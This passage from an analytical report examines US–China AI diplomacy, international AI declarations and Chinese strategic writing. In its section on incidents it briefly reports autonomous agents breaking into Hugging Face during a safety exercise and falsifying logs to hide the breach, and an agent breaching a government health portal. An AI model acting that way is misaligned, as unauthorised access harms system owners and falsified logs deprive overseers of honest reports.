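He also told CNBC that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States led in AI, and that keeping this lead was "of utmost importance". He did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead. Washington would put American best practices and values into the rules, he said, and then "roll those out to the world".

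Bessent's claim about Beijing can be interpreted in more than one way. A trailing state might join talks to obtain technology, as McGuire believes, or because it fears what the leader's models could do to it. Bessent may even have meant that a leading China would see no reason to talk. His remark about American values is more informative about his own government. It roughly fits the competition reading, in which a leading state wants its own tests and practices to become everyone's standard, but he was speaking to an American business audience and had reason to present the talks as a win.

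According to the newsletter, Washington became interested because the American lead had become small, which is nearly the reverse of Bessent's explanation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put Chinese models only six to twelve months behind Mythos, and a US government evaluation reportedly placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the frontier. Both explanations could be true if the lead gave Washington bargaining power but was small enough that China might close it.

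Geopolitechs suggests several uses that Washington might have for Chinese cooperation:

- If the United States made its companies submit powerful models for review before release, Chinese companies would gain ground unless they faced similar reviews.
- If it kept such models away from criminals and terrorists, the effort would fail if those groups could get equivalent models from China.
- It might want mutual limits on using frontier models for cyberwarfare, biological weapons research or attacks on civilian infrastructure.

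The US government could have wanted both to keep models from terrorists, which is a shared-risk motive, and to have Chinese companies face the same delays as American ones. Although the second motive is competitive, the resulting rule would make both countries' models safer.

According to the same newsletter, Chinese analysts saw a risk that joint testing under a bilateral arrangement could become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. They also thought a deal between the two powers alone could weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries, which it makes through the UN. A government that attended mainly for influence would have to weigh that loss against the standing it gained as Washington's partner.

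### New York and Washington, September 2026

By September 2026 the officials in charge had changed from 2024, when the foreign ministry led for China and the White House and State Department led for the United States. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for economic talks. The official Chinese report, carried by China Daily, mentions AI only in its closing sentence and does not describe what the two sides discussed. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* credits Bessent and He with creating the new dialogue.

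The trade officials' presence is no better evidence of motive than Yang's was in Geneva. Governments would send trade officials to bargain over chips, but these officials also already had a working relationship. Reports of the New York meeting name nobody who tests AI models.

Xi then spent three days in Washington. At the White House he said the two largest AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). That wording presents China as an equal partner of the United States in managing AI, which is in tension with Beijing's preference for the UN. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause his country to lose its lead.

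Besides the AI dialogue and the incident channel, the presidents agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, calls that meeting the "next exchange", which suggests that the White House counted the New York conversation as an earlier one.

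The main thing the presidents left open was what would count as an incident. Experts who spoke to VOA tried to fill in the details:

- **Paul Triolo**, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- **Kyle Chan** of Brookings expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.
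- **Melanie Sisson**, also of Brookings, separated accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

In Triolo's account, a useful channel would first require each government to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other about incidents, and probably assign technical staff to the channel. He thought the channel could be useful even when tensions were high, but that it would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information.

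Observers can watch whether governments meet these requirements. A country that wanted only a diplomatic success could announce a channel and stop there, giving up almost nothing. It would sacrifice more by forcing its own companies to disclose embarrassing failures and then sharing some of those disclosures with a rival. McGuire thought the limited results of September might be close to the most that relations would allow, but he granted that talks could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

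### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington expected from the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the text released by the Treasury, reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

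This agenda was wider than the one in May, when the announced protocol dealt with non-state groups. Sheehan recommends exchanging test methods, which would suit a state that wants to reduce AI risk for its own reasons. But Bessent was describing an expectation, and most of the speech concerned trade and investment. The Straits Times reported that he also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

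Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted about an hour. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its chip rules. The Commerce Department issued the change, but Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The Treasury, which was in charge of the dialogue, was thus also working on the restrictions that China most resents.

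Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout said both sides had pledged more cooperation on AI and drug control, but The Straits Times found no major breakthrough.

Trump's public statements on AI regulation varied that week. In his speech to the Asia-Pacific leaders, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" while conceding that AI had some bad elements and needed care, according to VOA. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's appeal. Trump then told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". On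 20 November he said that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), an article for The Epoch Times, reports these last remarks.

The statements are easier to reconcile if Trump objects to rules that other countries would help write but accepts a few that he and Xi agree on between themselves. That would preserve American freedom of action and could still reduce some risk. It would also let both leaders decide later what "moderate" means.

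#### Human control of military decisions

The most specific result came from Bessent's interview after the trip. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the interview, he described a narrower rule against launching a major military operation without human involvement. He did not define "major" or "involved", so a commander who approved a machine's recommendation after a few seconds would arguably comply with the rule.

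Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

No written statement from the talks contains the understanding. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a written joint declaration after meeting in Shenzhen that day, which said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That declaration repeated an old formula, whereas a new statement on military AI would have needed agreed definitions, which the two governments may not have had or wanted.

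The understanding would weaken McGuire's claim that nuclear weapons are unique if it led either military to give something up, but there is no public sign of that so far. Frudd reports that the US defence secretary announced plans in September for a command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Such a command could keep humans in charge of every major decision, but the plan hardly suggests that Washington expects to give up the military advantages of AI.

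Bessent insisted the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In May he had said there would be no AI talks without the American lead, so he may have been separating the military question from the rest of the dialogue.

#### Whether the November round took place

The White House had promised that the dialogue would hold a session by November, and experts had expected one around the Shenzhen summit. It is unclear whether it did, because no public record of a separate session, such as an announcement, delegate list or readout, has been found. On the day the presidents met, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the incident channel should be settled in the coming days.

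The two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the November exchange. Officials could also have met quietly, or later in the month. Without a readout, there is no way to tell whether the two sides exchanged any of the testing methods that Bessent mentioned on 10 November. If officials did meet, the most useful details would be whether anyone who tests models attended and whether the Chinese side raised chips again.

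### Did AI incidents prompt the talks?

Mythos appeared in April 2026, and later that month the Treasury put AI on the summit agenda. In July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA cites both cases to explain why an incident channel might be useful. In September, the presidents agreed to create one.

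The agenda fits the events fairly well, as we would expect if both governments feared accidents. Mythos raised the prospect of criminals with powerful hacking tools, and the May protocol was about criminals and terrorists. The Hugging Face agents had acted in ways nobody intended, and the September channel was for incidents.

Accidents were already a possible topic for the talks before the July break-in, however. According to Geopolitechs, The Wall Street Journal reported before the May summit that the planned talks could cover models that behave unexpectedly. The break-in may have made that topic more pressing, but its timing is weak evidence that it influenced the talks. Trump and Xi held summits in May, September and November, so any AI incident that summer would have come within a few months of one.

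Mythos could have alarmed the two governments for different reasons. Washington saw that banks and infrastructure were exposed, and that Chinese companies might have something similar within a year. For Beijing, the concern was that Anthropic, an American company, had a powerful tool for finding software weaknesses and shared it only with its own researchers and a small group of trusted outsiders. Beijing could fear being attacked with such a tool, falling further behind, or both, and would have wanted to talk to Washington in any of these cases.

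In June, after Mythos and before the Hugging Face break-in, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A month earlier, he had been promoting guardrails in Beijing. Bessent leads the dialogue on the American side, and he seems to have feared misuse, but less than he feared America losing its lead.

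The sequence of events is more informative about Washington than about Beijing. The Trump administration took up safety talks soon after Mythos appeared, so the model probably contributed to that decision. If China had wanted a dialogue all along, as McGuire says, the incidents of 2026 don't explain why it wanted one.

### What readouts cannot show

A government writes a readout for its own public, its allies and the other side, and it chooses what to include. Watson's statement on the Geneva talks left out China's protest about US restrictions, and the Chinese post did not mention that Washington had accused China of misusing AI. Neither readout mentions the joint research projects that, according to China-US Focus, China proposed. If that report is true, the proposal would be important for the competition reading.

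When both governments report the same thing, it very likely happened, since each has reasons to correct the other. It is harder to draw conclusions when neither mentions a subject. They may not have discussed it, may have disagreed about it, or may have made progress and wanted to protect it. The military understanding poses the opposite problem, because one participant, Bessent, has described an agreement that no text records.

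Readouts also omit most of the information needed to tell the motives apart. They list ministries but not who spoke, for how long or with what instructions. A complaint about chips appears in the readout the same way whether Chinese officials made it and then moved on, or refused to discuss testing until the Americans offered something. A record of what each side offered and what the other turned down would help most, but neither government published one after Geneva.

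## International forums that states joined, refused or founded

Most summits and United Nations votes produce a text and a list of the states that endorsed it, which is evidence missing from the US–China talks. The summits and votes also show how other governments behave.

The main series of summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, as Lele and Pradhan recount in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bletchley Park hosted an "AI Safety Summit", Paris an "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit". A separate series on military AI, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026.

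### How five governments responded

| Text | What it asked of states | US | China | UK | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | Share lessons on military AI and write national principles | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Declined |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Work together to assess AI's risks | Signed | Signed | Signed (host) | Signed | Signed |
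| US Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Adopt ten measures for responsible use | Led | Stayed out | Signed | Signed | – |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use; develop testing and legal reviews | Signed | Declined | Signed | Signed | – |
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | Support broad aims such as consumer rights and linguistic diversity | Declined | Signed | Declined | Signed (host) | Signed (co-host) |
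| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Address the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons | Did not support | Did not support | Did not support | Did not support | Did not support |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Assess risks, keep records, share information voluntarily | Declined | Declined | Signed | Signed | Declined |

A dash marks a choice not confirmed here. The table omits the 2024 Seoul AI summit and the New Delhi summit for the same reason. It also omits the American-led and Chinese-led General Assembly resolutions of 2024.

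The entries for A Coruña come from the official list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), and those for Bletchley come from a list in ThePrint. The entry for India's refusal in The Hague has the weakest source, an exam-coaching company's web page (Vajiram and Ravi, *Global Diplomacy on the Responsible Use of AI in Warfare*).

### The refusals in Paris

Sixty national governments endorsed the Paris declaration, according to the Law Gazette, but the American and British governments did not.

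The US government gave no reasons for its refusal. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, Shivaram reported in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (2025). He also warned other countries that relying on cheap technology from an authoritarian state meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions widespread speculation that the declaration's language on diversity and inclusion contributed to the refusal, which would mean the decision had little to do with AI safety.

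The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because it found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security. Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

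Britain said it refused to sign because the declaration did too little about danger, while Vance thought governments were already worrying too much. States with opposite attitudes to safety can therefore refuse the same declaration.

China's signature is just as hard to interpret. Newsday (2025) called it a surprise and reported that it widened the distance between the United States and the rest. Beijing gained that contrast while giving up almost nothing, which fits well with the view that it signed to gain influence. But the declaration dealt so little with frontier models that a government could have signed it whether or not it feared them.

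### China and the military texts

China endorsed the first REAIM document but neither of the next two. The documents became more specific over time, so at first glance China appears to endorse only vague ones.

The 2023 REAIM summit in The Hague adopted a mild Call to Action. Its signatories recognised a long list of opportunities and risks, and even agreed that adopting AI too slowly could put a military at a disadvantage. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), the endorsing countries stressed the need to put responsible use of military AI higher on the political agenda. All the permanent members of the UN Security Council except Russia agreed to the call, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. At the same conference, the United States presented its own framework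 and China recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

The Seoul conference went further, with states committing in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), known as the Blueprint for Action, to keep discussing test protocols, national oversight and human control over the use of force. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) lists 61 supporters. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the text. Asked by reporters about it, a Chinese spokesperson pointed to Xi's initiative on AI governance and gave no reason for the refusal, according to Fox News (2024).

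Three passages in the Blueprint might have put Beijing off. One says that humans must control all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. GZERO Media (2024) reported at the time that the White House had described China as unwilling to make this kind of commitment. Yet two months later, Xi joined Biden in the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons. Either Beijing changed its mind quickly or it objected to the Blueprint's wording. The word "informing" could extend the requirement beyond the launch order to early-warning systems and intelligence analysis.

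The Blueprint also calls for security measures to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, though it says these measures should not undermine fair access to AI for other purposes. A government under chip controls could still read this passage as endorsing those controls. The Blueprint also acknowledges the US Political Declaration. According to the SCMP, 45 countries, many of them American allies, had joined that declaration by November 2023, but China had not. China has not confirmed that it holds any of these objections.

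The A Coruña text is a harder case for the idea that Beijing simply avoids strong commitments. The document from REAIM (2026) has no clause on nuclear weapons at all. It does give more detail on national practice:

- risk assessments before deployment, with regular updates
- testing of each system for the uses it will actually have
- audit trails and incident reports
- a senior official in each government responsible for military AI
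- voluntary exchanges of information, visits to facilities and consideration of crisis communications

Several of these measures apply only where consistent with national security, so no government would have had to admit inspectors or give up weapons. China still declined, but its delegate praised openness and mutual learning and promised more exchanges with all countries, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

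China may have objected to the detail, preferred the UN, or seen no reason to sign when Washington would not.

### Commitment, host or government

The change of government is the simplest explanation for the shift in the United States' position. Under Biden it signed the Blueprint, which included the nuclear clause, and under Trump it refused a later text without one. If strong commitments had been the obstacle, it would probably have refused the Blueprint and signed the later text. The pattern rests on only two refusals under Trump, in Paris and A Coruña, and an American signature in New Delhi would weaken it.

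The host country explains little about whether China signs. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first two REAIM conferences together, and China signed at only one of them. It also signed at Bletchley, although the United Kingdom is a close ally of the United States. Who drafts the text may matter more, since China did not join the declaration that the United States drafted.

Delegates at A Coruña said that tension between the United States and its European allies made some of them hesitant to sign, Waldersee reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Poland and the three Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection, are missing from the Spanish list, but Finland and Ukraine are on it. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, but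 the Spanish list has since grown to 45.

The resolution's content mattered most in the 2025 vote on AI and nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained. This includes all five countries in the table, despite their different alliances, governments and attitudes to regulation. RSIS attributes the similar gap in the A Coruña text to nuclear powers not wanting conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. The United States and China had already endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in their own words, so they may accept the principle more readily when other countries don't define it.

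### Britain's invitation and its talks with China

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, defended inviting China to the Bletchley summit after his predecessor, Liz Truss, criticised the decision. He said that any serious AI strategy required at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reports the dispute and several experts' doubts.

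Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, pointed out that China was using advanced computer vision to watch its own population, which somewhat contradicts the values it endorsed in international agreements. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said American diplomats often complain that China puts its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change and biological risks. He thought Chinese officials might really fear advanced AI, but that joining the discussion could also give them time to develop their own.

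These objections do not refute Sunak's argument, because he did not claim that China's motives were good. A country can cause an accident whatever its reason for attending a summit, and excluding it does not make its models safer. The objections are relevant to how much Britain should have trusted a Chinese promise.

At the summit, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Drexel interpreted the second remark as a reference to chip restrictions that the United States had tightened two weeks earlier. On that reading, China complained about the restrictions at a multilateral meeting six months before it did so in Geneva.

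Drexel also suggested that Chinese leaders might push for strict international safety rules to slow the United States if they concluded that export controls had made it impossible to keep pace. McGuire, by contrast, expects a trailing China to refuse limits. If Drexel is right, a Chinese offer of strict limits would not by itself prove that Beijing feared AI.

Britain and China held their first governmental dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025, three months after taking opposite positions on the Paris declaration. AI Safety in China (2025), a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, lists the delegations. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese side, with officials from the planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. Chris Jones, who directs international science and technology at the Foreign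 Office, led the British side, which included officials from the technology and trade departments and the Cabinet Office.

Most of the same Chinese bodies had gone to Geneva the year before, but in a delegation led by the department that handles North America. An arms control official's work is probably more relevant to the subject than a regional diplomat's, although Beijing may have chosen one for the talks with Britain simply because it had fewer bilateral disputes to manage there.

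China said in its readout that both sides supported the "healthy, safe, and orderly development" of AI, help for developing countries and further exchanges. Britain had not published a readout when the newsletter appeared. Concordia thought frontier safety might have been on the agenda, given British interest in it, but could not confirm this. Shortly before the meeting, China's ambassador in London had called for risk testing and warned that "some in the UK" were stretching the idea of national security too far. China could therefore complain about technology restrictions without making them the subject of the dialogue.

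### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang presented it in Shanghai in 2025 and warned delegates of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

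The World AI Cooperation Organization is an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and reports a total of 10 African and 12 Asian members.

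Observers disagree about what the organisation is for. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents it as a response to developing countries' wish to close the gap in digital technology. An unsigned briefing, *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026), contrasts it with an American approach centred on export controls. Xiao reports that some people in Washington see it as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led partnership to secure supply chains for chips and AI. According to Xiao, this view has strengthened the impression that the two institutions are competing.

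Development aid can be useful to the country that receives it and also help the donor compete with a rival. Outlook Business reports that the organisation offers training, research partnerships and open-source models. A country that trains its engineers on Chinese models will probably keep using them, and may find Chinese technical standards more convenient than American ones.

There is less evidence that the organisation has a safety role. Its founding purpose includes safety, but none of these accounts describes a power to test models, investigate incidents or restrict a member. Publishing test results for Chinese models, or requiring members to report accidents, would support the shared-risk reading. So far, the organisation's membership and Li's speech fit the influence reading better.

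### What other states want

States without frontier models rarely explain their motives in full, but their choices suggest that many want access to the technology. China and Zambia set up a UN "Group of Friends" on AI capacity building in 2024. AI Safety in China reports that representatives from more than 70 countries and international organisations attended the group's second meeting in May 2025. That month, 37 people from 35 developing countries attended a workshop at Tsinghua University. According to the newsletter, few details are available on how China will carry out its wider plans.

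The three REAIM texts contain the same demand. All promise help for developing countries, and one of them, the Blueprint, also protects access to AI outside the military. Governments worried only about accidents would have less reason to insist on these provisions.

Several countries have joined forums on both sides of the rivalry. Brazil and Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration and then helped found the Shanghai organisation. Pakistan joined that organisation and endorsed the A Coruña text. These countries may want help from whoever offers it, or a vote in any forum where other states write rules.

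India's record suggests a more cautious approach. Vajiram and Ravi describe its policy on military AI as "watch-and-wait", and warn that India lost the chance to shape the rules on nuclear arms control because it hesitated. Lele and Pradhan, writing at an Indian defence institute before the New Delhi summit, wanted outcomes that were workable in India and served its strategic interests. Hosting the summit gave India more influence over the agenda without requiring it to accept limits on its forces.

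South Korea gained standing and business from the REAIM conferences. After the 2024 conference, its foreign ministry called the country a "global pivotal state" and noted that Korean companies had used an exhibition there to promote military AI products to foreign visitors. South Korea and the Netherlands also sponsored two General Assembly resolutions on military AI, which took ideas from the conferences to states that had not attended.

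This record has less evidence that states sought protection from other countries' accidents. The best evidence is the UN vote on AI and nuclear weapons, because the resolution passed without support from any nuclear-armed state. Countries that could suffer from a nuclear accident but not cause one were asking the nuclear powers to take more care. This only partly matches the shared-risk prediction for third states, since those countries were not giving anything up. RSIS reports that an expert commission set up through REAIM had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts, but the A Coruña text includes none of these.

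### What a signature costs

The summit declarations and REAIM documents are not binding, so a government can sign one without changing what it does. RSIS treats the number of endorsements as a measure of support for limits on military AI. By that measure, support weakened when endorsements fell from 61 in Seoul to 45 in A Coruña, but if delegates hesitated because of relations with Washington, the fall was partly due to those relations.

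Founding an organisation is a larger commitment than signing a declaration, and RSIS suggests that states are wary of new bodies because of the resources needed to sustain them. China nevertheless offered to host one, which is good evidence that Beijing wants the organisation to exist. The offer does not show whether Beijing would accept restraint, because a government that wanted only influence would also pay for a headquarters. Opening a military AI facility to foreign visitors, which the A Coruña text suggests but does not require, would be much stronger evidence of willingness to accept restraint.

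## Speeches, strategy documents and expert testimony

Outside summits and joint texts, each government explains AI to its own officials, soldiers and voters in speeches and strategy documents. Some of these state aims that a diplomat would not mention to a rival, though foreigners read them too.

### China's leaders on control and competition

Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and devoted one of its four parts to safety, according to Xiao. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems so that AI would always stay under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) adds that he wanted governments to keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". Loss of control usually means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Xi's use of the phrase is notable because Americans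 have tended to raise this danger more than the Chinese in Track II meetings.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an advocacy group that wants governments to coordinate on AI, chose statements that show China's willingness to do so. For example, in 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. Most of the officials MIRI quotes were speaking to foreigners.

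Chinese leaders have put more weight on competition when addressing domestic audiences. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, points to the 2017 national AI plan, which listed a stronger international position as AI's main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. In 2018 Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that AI was a "strategic lever" in the global technology contest. Both texts predate ChatGPT by at least four years, so they are poor evidence of how Chinese leaders see the dangers of today's models.

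A newer framework of AI risks, published by China's internet regulator, borrows many phrases from the international safety community. Colville also found unusually frank expert commentary issued with it, according to which the framework would "gain international trust" and so help Chinese AI "expand globally". This is direct evidence for the influence reading, and partly for the competition reading because foreign sales are at stake. It doesn't show that the framework is insincere, since a regulator can want both to reduce risks and to help Chinese companies sell abroad.

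### The quarrel over slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He wrote that a slowdown would require China's cooperation. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and that the United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes the responses.

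Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Guo was responding to an essay that combined a slowdown with measures against China. The remarks KPBS quotes condemn the hostility but don't address the slowdown, so they don't show whether Beijing would accept one. A proposal that slowed both countries equally and left out the chip controls would have been a better test of that.

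Guo had responded similarly in February 2025, after Vance accused authoritarian governments of misusing AI. Guo opposed "drawing ideological lines" and stretching the concept of national security, according to The Nation's *China urges against drawing 'ideological lines' in AI development*. Both times, he was defending China against an American accusation, and a spokesperson in that position is unlikely to volunteer what his own government fears about AI.

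On the same day Guo spoke, Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

### Washington's race and its security orders

The Trump administration opened its July 2025 AI Action Plan by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In the plan, the administration proposed to remove regulatory barriers, build AI infrastructure faster and buy more AI for the government, especially the Defense Department.

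Not all of Trump's officials saw AGI as the goal of the race. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined winning as the world running on American rather than Chinese technology. The difference matters for the race models because a government competing for customers can come second and still do well, whereas one that expects the first AGI to bring lasting dominance has much more reason to take risks.

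In June 2026 the administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. According to Xiao, they deal mainly with cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use of advanced AI. They promote tests of frontier models and closer work between government and companies. She counts them, along with Xi's speech, as signs that the two governments are converging. The two documents fit the parallel-interest reading fairly well, because Washington issued them for its own protection and before the new dialogue with China had begun.

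Trump's statements are mostly about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote him declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promising that the United States would stay ahead of China. They cite a September 2026 New York Times report in which he said a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. Two months later, after Shenzhen, he accepted some joint guardrails with Xi but had not changed his mind about winning.

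### "Struggle" in Chinese military writing

McGuire supports his view of Beijing's motives with Chinese military thought. He writes that leading strategists call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and that they say Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He does not name the texts, but *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) traces the word "struggle" to the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, by the Chinese Academy of Military Sciences.

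*The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015), published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, translates excerpts in which Chinese military writers say that large nuclear powers use nuclear arms control to keep their superiority and weaken their rivals. The writers also say that it helps prevent nuclear war, limit its destruction and save money, and they call these benefits the main reasons arms control continues worldwide. Because they apply the word "struggle" to China's nuclear relations generally, it probably sounded less damning to their readers than it does in English.

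Because China's nuclear force was small and weak, they advised the country to build up its strength first and join serious negotiations later, from a better position. They also warned against acting hastily when China had "an inaccurate grasp of the opponents' motives". McGuire is therefore right that these strategists expected China to catch up before it accepted limits. But they gave the reason a frightened state would give in the security dilemma. China doubted its rival's intentions and had little to fall back on if it misjudged them.

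Other Chinese strategists disagree. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu Riqiang of Renmin University draws nearly the opposite lesson from the US–Soviet negotiations to the one McGuire reports. He argues that regular dialogue and openness about military modernisation helped the superpowers avoid miscalculation, and that Beijing should learn from this. Ge Jun, a researcher and serving officer, wants China to pursue confidence-building measures with the United States, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank that publishes translations of Chinese articles.

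Writing about cyberspace may be a better guide to AI than writing about nuclear weapons, because software, like AI, is hard to count and inspect. On this subject, the military authors sound closer to McGuire's description. Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order* quotes General Hao Yeli, who described the writing of cyber rules as great powers "playing a chess game of interests". Major General Ye Zheng called it a "security struggle". If Chinese officers think of AI rules in the same way, they will examine any American proposal for its effect on the balance of power, and American officers would probably do the same with a Chinese one.

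The government's public papers on arms control are milder. Across three white papers, Beijing has presented arms control as part of a peaceful path to development, with the UN at the centre, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*. In what appears to be the latest white paper, hosted by the Chinese research database NCPSSD, the government lists military AI among the technologies that threaten strategic stability. In the next paragraph it complains about countries that cut supply chains and deny technology to developing states. The same two concerns appeared together in Geneva.

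### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution that promised a system for overseeing AI *anquan*. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) translates the word as "safety". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who study AI governance, translate it as "security" in The Wire China. An English reader could take "safety" to be about accidents and "security" to be about enemies.

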